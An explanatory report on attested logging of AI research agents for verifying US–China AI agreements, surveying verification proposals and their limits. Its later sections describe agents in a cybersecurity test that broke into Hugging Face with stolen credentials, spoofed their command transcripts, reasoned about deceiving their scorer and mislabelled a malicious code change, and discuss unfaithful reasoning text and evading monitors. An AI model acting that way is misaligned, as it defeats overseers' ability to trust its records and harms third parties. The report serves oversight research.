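# Tamper-Evident Logging and Attestation of AI Agent Activity in Data Centers

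## What attested logging is and who it has to convince

Attested logging records what computers do so that a party who distrusts their owner can still rely on the record. A device or program writes down each event, signs the entry with a cryptographic key and adds it to an append-only log, in which nobody can change or remove an earlier entry without detection. Evidence from the chips themselves ties the entries to particular machines. Researchers in AI governance have proposed records of this kind for agreements between rival states. Such an agreement might cover AI research that AI systems carry out themselves.

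Suppose the United States and China agree to limit that research. Each side may still let its AI systems write ordinary software, serve customers and test models for safety, but neither may let them design a more capable successor. Six months later, each government has to show the other what its systems did. A satellite photograph shows that a data center exists, and a power meter shows that it is busy, but permitted and forbidden work look alike from outside. The evidence that would distinguish them is in digital files, which the party under suspicion holds and can rewrite. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state may refuse to restrain itself in the first place if it cannot check its rival, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage.

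The prover is the state or developer that runs the monitored data center and has to show that it complies. The verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims, such as a rival state or an international body. A research agent is an AI system that carries out steps of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and reading results, with little human direction.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret. It assumes the verifier is a similar alliance trying to use the inspection to steal model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), code and training data. A workable system therefore has to convince the verifier that the records are accurate and the prover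 that the equipment leaks nothing. The prover's concern is real. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Donald Trump told reporters after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A government with that view will not hand over its agents' transcripts. In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives only cryptographic fingerprints, while the prover keeps the readable records on site and later opens a random sample inside a sealed environment.

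### An example site

This section uses an imaginary data center with illustrative figures to show the quantities involved. It has 10,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations) and draws 12 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling, networking and ordinary servers. It runs 30,000 research agents, each producing 50 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.

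Together the agents produce 1.5 million tokens a second, or about 130 billion a day. Human inspectors can only sample this record, because reading one day's output would take roughly 800,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. That estimate excludes the files and experimental results that the agents had read.

One percent of the site is 100 accelerators, 120 kilowatts and 300 agents. Whether 300 hidden agents would matter depends on the agreement. Cankaya's stated aim is that evasion should be either very likely to be detected or too small to be consequential, but he leaves what scale counts as consequential as an open question for his readers.

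### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used one, "hello" gives 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a hard-to-guess input from its hash. A whole day of text from the example site would also give 64 characters, and changing a single token would produce a different string.

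A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a recording device in Nevada signs a hash, an official in Beijing can confirm that the device's key produced the signature and that the hash has not changed since. As long as neither side has copied the private key, the prover cannot later deny that the device signed an entry, and the verifier cannot forge one.

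A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of data that fixes its content without revealing it. Say the prover takes the entry "job 4127: safety evaluation", attaches a long random number, hashes the two together and sends the hash to the verifier on Monday. In March the verifier asks to see the entry. The prover produces the text and the random number, and the verifier hashes them again. If the prover has rewritten the entry, the hashes differ. Log entries are often easy to guess, so without the random number the verifier could hash every likely description on Monday and see which one matched.

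Remote attestation adds a signed statement of a machine's hardware and the software it is running, with the signature rooted in a key inside a chip. This ties a log entry to a particular machine in a particular state, whereas a signature alone ties it only to whoever holds the key.

### Five claims that a record might support

One log entry from the example site records that at 14:05, agent 812 started a job on 64 accelerators to train an existing model further on new data. A prover who presents this entry may be asking the verifier to believe any of five things, and each needs its own evidence.

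1. The entry is the one that the prover originally made. A hash and a signature are enough for this, provided that the verifier received the commitment soon after 14:05. They do nothing against an entry that was false from the start.
2. The entry came from this machine. Here the verifier needs attestation, and with it some confidence in whoever designed, made and shipped the chip. Cankaya thinks that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments", and so he refuses to let the system rest on any single chain of trust.
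3. The logged computation really ran. A genuine machine can record one job and run another. One check is replay: someone runs the logged computation again from the same inputs and sees whether it gives the logged output.
4. Nothing is missing. No signature covers an entry that nobody wrote. The verifier needs measurements that do not pass through the log, such as power or network traffic, and has to compare them with the activity in it, a procedure called reconciliation.
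5. The work had a permitted purpose. Somebody has to read the record and judge it against the rules.

The last two are the hardest. Baker and colleagues divide verification in a way that helps explain the difficulty with missing entries. They separate checking a state's declared uses of computing power from checking that it has no undeclared ones. They then divide undeclared uses into unexplained activity at known data centers and entire data centers that nobody has disclosed. A log at the example site can help check for unexplained activity there, but it contains nothing about a second building elsewhere. Finding that building is a matter for intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and chip tracking.

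Keeping complete records is difficult even for an owner with nothing to hide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use agents, cautions that its usage figures cover most, but not all, of that use because the tools change so fast. A verifier would have trouble telling an honest prover with similar gaps from a dishonest one.

Purpose is hard to establish because the same act can serve permitted and forbidden ends. An agent that speeds up a piece of numerical code may be lowering the cost of serving customers or preparing the next training run, and the code is identical in either case. Cankaya calls the covert use of approved models for prohibited purposes the most challenging violation to defend against. He also doubts that it helps much to know the total number of operations used to train a model or the split between training and everyday use.

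An episode at OpenAI supports his point. On August 7, 2026, the company tightened security around its Astra model after early signs of critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by a further 59.2 percent. About 85 percent of that computing power went to other classes of model, and the total hardly changed. An observer who saw only the total could easily have missed the restriction.

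### Covert adversaries

A verifier has to decide how much detection is enough, because no proposed design is claimed to stop every violation. Most proposals base their answer on an idea from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs. Earlier work had mostly assumed either participants who follow the protocol while trying to learn extra information, or participants who may do anything at all. Protection against the first kind was too weak for many settings, while protection against the second was often too inefficient to use. Aumann and Lindell defined a covert adversary, which falls between the two and will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. They thought this described much of the behavior in business,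 politics and diplomacy.

The definition includes a number ε, the deterrence factor, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy gives the cheater a probability p of success, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × p. Cheating can still succeed, but the protocol is much more efficient. In one construction, one side prepares several scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens all but one to check them. With three copies and each input split into three parts, ε is one half, and it rises to about nine tenths with ten copies and ten parts. The same reasoning applies to auditing a random sample of a log.

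Cankaya turns this into a rule for treaties. Let q be the chance of detection, C the cheater's loss if caught, and G the expected gain from cheating. The system deters cheating when q × C is greater than G. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the loss has to exceed five times the gain. The chance of detection grows over time because a covert adversary has to stay hidden on every occasion. If each day of cheating carried an independent 1 percent risk of exposure, the risk over 180 days would be about 84 percent.

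That conclusion depends on the daily risks being independent. Cankaya points out that an attacker can rehearse on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only the methods that worked reliably. A method that has defeated the replica a thousand times may well keep working every day, in which case the chance of detection does not build up over time.

The other two quantities, G and C, are just as uncertain. A government that expects secret research to bring it a decisive lead may put G so high that no plausible penalty outweighs it. C depends on what other states would do after a discovery, which depends on whether they can be sure of what they found. A hash that fails to match might come from deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or a fault in the checking software. Deterrence weakens if the prover can always blame a malfunction, but false alarms will destroy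 the agreement if the verifier treats every fault as a breach. Cankaya proposes measuring the ordinary error rate in advance and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues add a rule from nuclear non-proliferation that the parties can presume a state is in violation if it refuses to cooperate with the checks, for example by declining to open an awkward record.

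Aumann and Lindell also distinguish versions of their definition by what a cheater gains when caught. In the strictest version, the cheater learns nothing from the attempt. In a weaker version, the cheater keeps what it took, which they compare to a bank robber who may keep the money after arrest. An audit months after the event resembles the weaker version, because a state that has used forbidden agents to find a better training method still has the method when the inspectors find out. Since nobody can take that gain back, the penalty has to outweigh it.

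### Agent-led research in 2026

The leading laboratories already report research agents at the scale of the example site. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in September 2026. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude leads or collaborates closely with staff in more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude works fully autonomously. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code above 80 percent as of May.

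OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still chose the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

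These are the companies' measurements of themselves, and they describe how much work agents do, not how fast AI improves. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the think tank IFP judged that the trend towards automation has empirical support but that its effect on the pace of progress is much less clear. Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August.

Anthropic's figures also show that detailed records of agent activity already exist. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before execution, making more than a billion decisions over the month and blocking about one action in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Anthropic keeps these records for its own safety purposes,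 and outsiders have to rely on the company's account of them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. That may reassure the public at home, but no government is likely to offer the same access to a rival's officials.

Political interest has grown but has not produced an agreement that would need such a log. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November, but Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,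 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in late November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but that neither side explained how this would work in practice.

No treaty limits what research agents may do, and no data center runs an attested log for a foreign verifier. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware-based methods until research and engineering have made substantial progress. They note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. A fully verifiable data center is still one of IFP's recommendations.

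## From logging training runs to logging research agents, 2023–2026

The first detailed proposals for logging AI work between rival states dealt with the training of large models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme to assure governments that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. Firmware (low-level software that runs on the chip itself) occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form an inspector can retrieve later. The developer keeps a training transcript with enough information to show how the run produced those weights, and the inspector checks the snapshot against it. Governments also monitor the chip supply chain, so that a developer cannot avoid the snapshots by gathering untracked chips.

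This suits training because the weights change throughout a run. A large run also occupies many chips for a long time, so even occasional snapshots would probably detect it. Snapshots would reveal much less about a research agent, which usually runs on a finished model with fixed weights. Every snapshot would show the same approved model, whatever the agent was working on.

### Accounting for computing power

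Two surveys in 2024 still focused on training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covered how to locate AI chips, rule out a large training run on known chips, and show that a model evaluation is authentic.

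To rule out a large training run, Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms it, for instance by replaying part of the declared work. The prover then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The replay has to take place in a data center that both sides trust not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They focus on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, but acknowledge that later agreements might have to cover inference, the running of a trained model.

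Baker and colleagues covered deployment as well as training in July 2025. Besides looking for undeclared activity, their verifier confirms that the prover's models and outputs came from the declared process, and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

- Security features inside AI chips could give the clearest view of what the chips do, but a rival may distrust the suppliers.
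- Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable, could work with existing chips, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.
- Sensors for quantities such as power could also work with existing chips, but probably need a separate trusted cluster to analyse the results.
- Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies form the last three layers. They need little new technology, but a small and loyal group might keep its secret from all of them.

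In the same month, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) described a scheme in which governments would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a separate data center, verified by both sides, to run the confidential checks. Harack and colleagues thought this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

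Baker and colleagues limited their report to uses that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves smaller activities alone. Much AI research falls below that limit.

### Why a count of training compute misses research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), a workshop paper, draws on Barnett's study of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations in total, for about half of those innovations.

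The example site shows how this affects compute accounting. Suppose its 10,000 accelerators are H100s that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 percent of their rated speed. In a 30-day month, the site has 7.2 million chip-hours. If the registry accounts for 99 percent of them, the remaining 72,000 are enough for about 10²³ operations. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take eight years. But the same remainder would be enough for about 100 experiments of 10²¹ operations every month, so a registry accurate enough to rule out a large training run can still miss a research program made up of many small experiments.

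Agents also advance research through inference alone. An agent that proposes an idea, writes the code to test it and interprets the result is not training a model, so a limit on training compute does not apply to this work.

Scher notes that many ideas that work in small tests fail in larger ones, and that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training. A cheater would therefore want to run larger tests, which are easier to detect. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of computing power holds back AI research, so it is unclear how much protection the need for larger tests gives.

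Governments could once have compensated by monitoring researchers. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to interview and monitor. Agents weaken this approach because anyone with the weights and enough chips can copy them. However, Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

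### Research restrictions and the catalogue of 28 mechanisms

MIRI, the institute where Scher and Cankaya work, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It combines controls on chips with restrictions on research. The draft requires each party to prohibit and prevent the restricted research but gives little detail about enforcement.

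The website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a draft treaty whose Article IX covers how to verify such a ban. It proposes that an international agency interview researchers, track their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The parties may add other methods, but the article's own list does not include logs of machine activity.

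Scher's 2026 paper uses the MIRI draft as its framework and catalogues 28 mechanisms in four groups, which cover secret projects, declared high-risk organisations, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous models and methods. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by priority, based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits, but doesn't score them. Seven of the 28 involve reviewing code or recording digital activity.

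| Mechanism | Place in its group | What inspectors or their software would examine |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted code review | 1st of 12, declared organisations | All research and production code, possibly experiment logs and documents |
| Employee-monitoring software | 3rd of 12, declared organisations | Activity on researchers' work devices |
| Recordkeeping and disclosure on request | 10th of 12, declared organisations | Meeting notes, code changes and compute workloads, or a signed ledger of code |
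| Review of training for novel methods | 1st of 5, declared chips | The code of training runs on monitored chips |
| Monitoring of inference content | 2nd of 5, declared chips | Prompts, tool use and model outputs |
| Review of training data | 3rd of 5, declared chips | Logged training data |
| Broad chip-use monitoring | 4th of 5, declared chips | Signs of experiments, such as power draw and memory use |

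The signed ledger of code, the closest match to an attested log, is part of a mechanism near the bottom of its group. Scher thinks organisations would accept recordkeeping more readily than resident auditors, but that it gives weaker evidence.

He considers automated code review and inference monitoring the best methods for declared organisations. In a code review, an AI system could report that a program contains a forbidden training method without showing the program to a human inspector. Outsiders would still need assurance that the right review took place every time, that nobody had tricked the reviewing system, and that the system was not sabotaging the check.

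Inference monitoring faces a similar problem. Many companies already run classifiers on their models' inputs and outputs to detect misuse, and Scher expects little difficulty in adding AI research to the prohibited uses. Proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder. An attested log could provide a tamper-evident record of the classifier's inputs and outputs, but it could not show that no inference had bypassed the classifier.

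Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and none of these seven mechanisms can observe one directly. Reviewing training code may help indirectly, because someone who finds a better method on a small secret cluster may want to use it on a large monitored one, where a reviewer could notice that the method was new.

### Recording every forward pass

In a 2026 working paper, Cankaya calls for evidence that identifies every forward pass and ties it to the hardware and time at which it ran, a much finer record than compute accounting provides. A forward pass is one run of data through a model, and a language model usually needs one for each new token it writes. The basic record would be the input and output tokens, with fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as an optional extra check.

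Cankaya's reason is that negotiators cannot know in advance which rules they will need. With a complete record, the verifier could in principle check any rule, and could search old records again with better software. A cheater would have to guess what that future software might detect. Cankaya is unsure whether this is too demanding, and asks his readers.

He also wants the equipment to fit existing AI hardware, to be ready in weeks or months, and to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026), a paper on the network taps that could collect such evidence, does not specify which workloads an agreement should allow.

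The order of work has changed since 2023. In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the forum version of Cankaya's paper, a reply suggests verifying inference first. Inspectors would rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

### Plan A and the IFP recommendations

The AI Futures Project, a group that includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It describes a whole agreement between the United States and China, including how they would share information and what would happen if the deal failed. Kokotajlo sets out four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

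1. The two countries prohibit rapid jumps in capability driven by automated AI research. Progress continues more slowly, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives around 2040.
2. Developers publish what happens in their research clusters, including model designs and training methods. Data centers that serve customers stay private.
3. Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead.
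4. If the agreement collapses, the data centers built under it are lost. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new sites, or both might build in third countries where a rival could destroy the equipment without starting a war.

Each government would regulate its own companies, while the others could check what those companies were doing. The proposal estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that this plan, or something like it, will happen.

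*Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the two countries would move nearly all their AI chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could inspect. It cites the project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. It also forecasts that the monitoring technology will take one or two years to prepare, but the forecast comes from a supporter who had recently recommended grants for organisations developing that technology.

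Research clusters would publish part of what they would otherwise log confidentially. A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, covers who should know about experiments and training runs, and how soon. At the private sites, Plan A relies on limiting network traffic, wiping memory and replaying sampled work to show that the machines run approved models and do not train new ones. These checks alone would not show whether an approved model was designing experiments for use elsewhere.

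Good records would not settle every dispute. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. Other companies and nonprofits quickly notice because the research is public, and an argument begins over whether the work should continue. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disagreements short of destroying the data centers.

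IFP is more cautious about slowing research and focuses on preparation. It proposes that the US government first specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If developers cross a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. Checking whether developers follow such a policy would require records that distinguish between kinds of research.

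Six of IFP's 23 recommendations concern verification technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would set up hardware test sites for government, companies and nonprofits, run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. IFP also wants research programs at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing power without a rival's cooperation. IFP separately recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

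### How the proposals compare

The table leaves out IFP's recommendations, which concern the institutions that would develop the technology.

| Proposal | Object logged | Trust assumption | Retrofit or new hardware | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Weight snapshots and training transcripts | The chip's firmware saves genuine snapshots | Firmware on AI chips | Design proposal |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Registry of chip activity | Both sides trust the site that reruns work | Inspections of existing sites, with some retrofitted devices | Inspections possible at once; most other methods need years of research |
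| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Chip activity, network traffic and physical measurements | Varies by layer, from chip suppliers to jointly vetted devices | Both | Staff-based layers nearly ready; hardware layers need substantial research |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | AI development and deployment in data centers | Both sides verify the site that runs the checks | New narrow-purpose devices in data centers | A few years with serious effort |
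| Scher, 2026 | Code, training runs, prompts, tool use and outputs | Inspectors can confirm that automated review covers everything | Varies by mechanism | Chip-use checks need significant research |
| Cankaya, 2026 | Evidence of every forward pass | Each side trusts only its own processors; both inspect simple optical parts | Retrofit | Working draft |
| Plan A, 2026 | Published research activity and the use of private sites | Each side's auditors can confirm that the equipment is intact | Retrofit, and equipment in new data centers | One to two years, by a supporter's estimate |

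Only Scher's catalogue directly proposes checking agent actions for forbidden AI research, by monitoring prompts, tool use and outputs. Cankaya's record would contain much of the same material, and one of his sample rules would keep communication between AI agents readable. But his examples of prohibited use are covert influence campaigns, fraud and help with dangerous weapons, so applying his system to research agents extends it. Plan A and IFP both aim at automated research but describe it mainly in terms of clusters, experiments and types of activity. Shavit's scheme and the proposals of 2024 and 2025 deal with models, training runs and workloads, so a designer would have to add the record of what each agent did.

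Engineers have begun to test some of the parts. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the hardware firm is building to combine network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes both failures and successes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing, which protects data inside a processor during computation, usable today on a limited scale for less sensitive work. Highly sensitive work would need serious investment in data center security.

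Amodo Design suggests that such equipment might eventually prove, for example, that the computers used for a company's internal AI research are running a specific model that has passed agreed tests.

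## What a signed log can show about the purpose of an agent's work

A full record of one agent's work could have eight fields, and each says something different about purpose.

| Field | What it can reveal about purpose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task, in the words of whoever set it | The reason for the task, which the prompt may omit or misstate |
| Model version | Whether the agreement permits this model | The nature of the work, since an approved model can do forbidden research |
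| Reasoning text | The aims and plans that the agent wrote down | Whether the text matches how the model reached its decision |
| Tool calls | The files, websites and programs that the agent used | Why it needed them |
| Code changes | What the software now does differently | Where anyone will use it |
| Jobs launched | The program, data and number of chips, and often whether the job trains a model | Whether the training serves a product or a more capable successor |
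| Results | What the agent measured, such as speed or skill at a task | What people do with the finding |
| Task-giver | The person, team or other agent behind the request | Whether that team's stated role is genuine |

Each entry also needs an identifier for its task and hashes of the files that the agent read and wrote, so that the verifier can connect the logged events.

### A faster attention kernel

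Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones, and it takes a large share of the computation when the text is long. A kernel is a small program that runs such a step directly on an accelerator. Suppose that agent 2071 at the example site speeds up the attention kernel, and the log contains these signed entries:

- The prompt asks for a faster kernel for texts of more than 32,000 tokens, with the same outputs as before.
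- The agent runs on an approved model.
- It reads 14 files, rewrites 220 lines of code and runs 40 short speed tests on one accelerator.
- The new kernel is 18 percent faster, and its outputs match the old ones.

All of this fits a team that wants to process customers' long documents more cheaply, but it fits equally well with a team preparing to train a successor model on long documents. The code is a partial clue. Serving a model needs only the forward pass, while training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, so a faster backward pass would suggest training. But a faster backward pass could also be meant for permitted fine-tuning, and a kernel that speeds up only the forward pass could still help with training, because reinforcement learning spends much of its computing power on generating text.

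To decide between the two explanations, the verifier has to look beyond these entries. It can start by following the task identifiers back from agent 2071 to the origin of the task. That might be a request from the team that serves customers, filed after the cost of long documents rose, or a planning agent that had also told 20 other agents to redesign parts of the same model.

Later use of the code is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of the task. If the log contains a hash of the code that each job loaded, the verifier can list every job that used the new kernel and see whether any of them trained a model. But changing a single comment changes the hash, so software would have to compare the programs themselves. The training run might also not start for months, or might take place at another site that this log doesn't cover. The same kernel might also be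 used in both a product and a prohibited training run.

The experiments around a task can help show its purpose sooner. Speed tests on a finished model fit either explanation. If the agent trains a series of small models from scratch, each with a different attention design, and then compares how well they learned, the work looks much more like research on a successor.

The verifier also needs a way to record that it doesn't know. *AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents from records of their work, uses three verdicts: the evidence establishes every requirement, it establishes a violation, or it establishes neither. For the four entries above, the verdict about purpose would be "unknown". If the agreement barred new kernels from training runs and the log showed a training run loading this kernel, the verdict would become a violation. The prover could not undo that verdict by losing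 the original task request, because under *AgentEval*'s rules an established violation can stand even when an unrelated fact is missing.

### False statements with valid signatures

If the task-giver field reads "customer-serving team", the signature shows which key signed those words, but the team may never have made the request.

In Cankaya's design, the prover writes a manifest that labels the recorded data by workload, and the sealed environment checks each label against the data. It can confirm that a stretch of network traffic contains the answer to a particular request, but this does not show why someone made the request.

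Agents can also put false information into a record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another and together broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents replaced part of the system that executed their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

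The investigators found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. All were small and obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler cases. If a logging program had signed the transcripts as they arrived, every signature would have been valid. Writing a misleading description takes even less skill. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave the change an innocuous label.

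Software can catch some false statements by comparing log entries with each other. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares AI verifiers on 100 recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent. The verifiers check, for example, whether the agent used the required sources, took its steps in order and reported figures that match its tools' outputs. Such checks would expose an agent that misreported a genuine speed test, but not one that had altered the test's recorded output, as the agents in the Hugging Face case learned to do.

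### How far reasoning text reflects the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is the only log field where an agent may state its purpose outright. But the model generates this text in the same way as its other output, and it can reach a decision through reasoning it does not write down. When researchers planted hints in exam questions, models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought.

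The reasoning text in the Hugging Face transcripts was unusually revealing. Agents wrote openly about deceiving the program they expected to score their work. At least 20 percent showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR is not sure why. One explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading them.

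If so, the value of reasoning text depends on a training decision that the prover controls. A state that planned to cheat could train its agents to write innocent reasoning. One of Cankaya's sample rules would require the parties to keep chains of thought monitorable, by which he means that the AI cannot do its tasks without them and that they accurately reflect its goals and actions. Somebody would have to test every approved model for that property, and again after further training. Until then, a written plan to build a successor is strong evidence of a violation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of compliance.

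### Inferring motive from the Hugging Face records

The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning and a message board on which roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers.

The break-in alone would fit either motive. The agents had already found a way to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, but their messages and reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an investigator who knew the real scoring system but had never read what the agents wrote would have had little reason to suspect this motive.

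In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had at some point received work that came from a single coordinating agent, often through other agents. A log that named only the immediate task-giver would not have shown these indirect connections.

Three people could not have read all the transcripts in six days on site. Many ran to millions of tokens, about as much as one agent at the example site writes in a day. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, analysing one day's work by the example site's 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million.

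The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that took the investigators some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The one that summarised the malicious code change did not clearly say that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

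GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had, and they doubted they would have noticed. A verifier that used the prover's models to read the prover's logs would face the same difficulty and have more reason to worry about it.

OpenAI's cooperation made the work possible. The company supplied further records on request, and nine of its researchers answered questions. But the transcripts covered only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board, and the investigators could not run the main model involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Investigators would try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and determine whether the agents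 would have done worse things in other circumstances, neither of which they could do from transcripts alone.

### Automated inspectors

Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind its estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development. The ratings measure how much of the work the AI directed, not what the work was for. To rely on them, a rival government would also have to accept one Claude model's judgement of another's work.

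Clio, another Anthropic system, analyses the content of customers' conversations with Claude. According to Cankaya, Clio can detect coordinated misuse while passing only high-level summaries to human staff, and Anthropic deliberately keeps Clio's findings from triggering automatic enforcement. A similar tool might show a verifier that hundreds of agents had worked on attention kernels in March, but the verifier would have to look more closely to establish what any one kernel was for.

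Hausenloy and Li built an inspector agent, an AI system that reads records and judges whether the work they describe was permitted. It uses Claude and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that led to the verdict. Their demonstration used readings of power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature to tell training from inference and classify the model's size. Such readings would not distinguish between the two explanations for the kernel, because agent 2071 would run the same 40 speed tests in either case.

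*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an inspector that answers questions about the meaning of records while keeping the records private. The verifier's agent sends questions to an auditor agent inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Before the audit, the prover hashes every file and gives the auditor a signed list, so that the prover cannot swap a file partway through. The auditor searches and reads the files, but it may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions restricts the verifier to about 80 bits per session. The prover and the auditor both sign a chain of hashes that covers the files and the answers.

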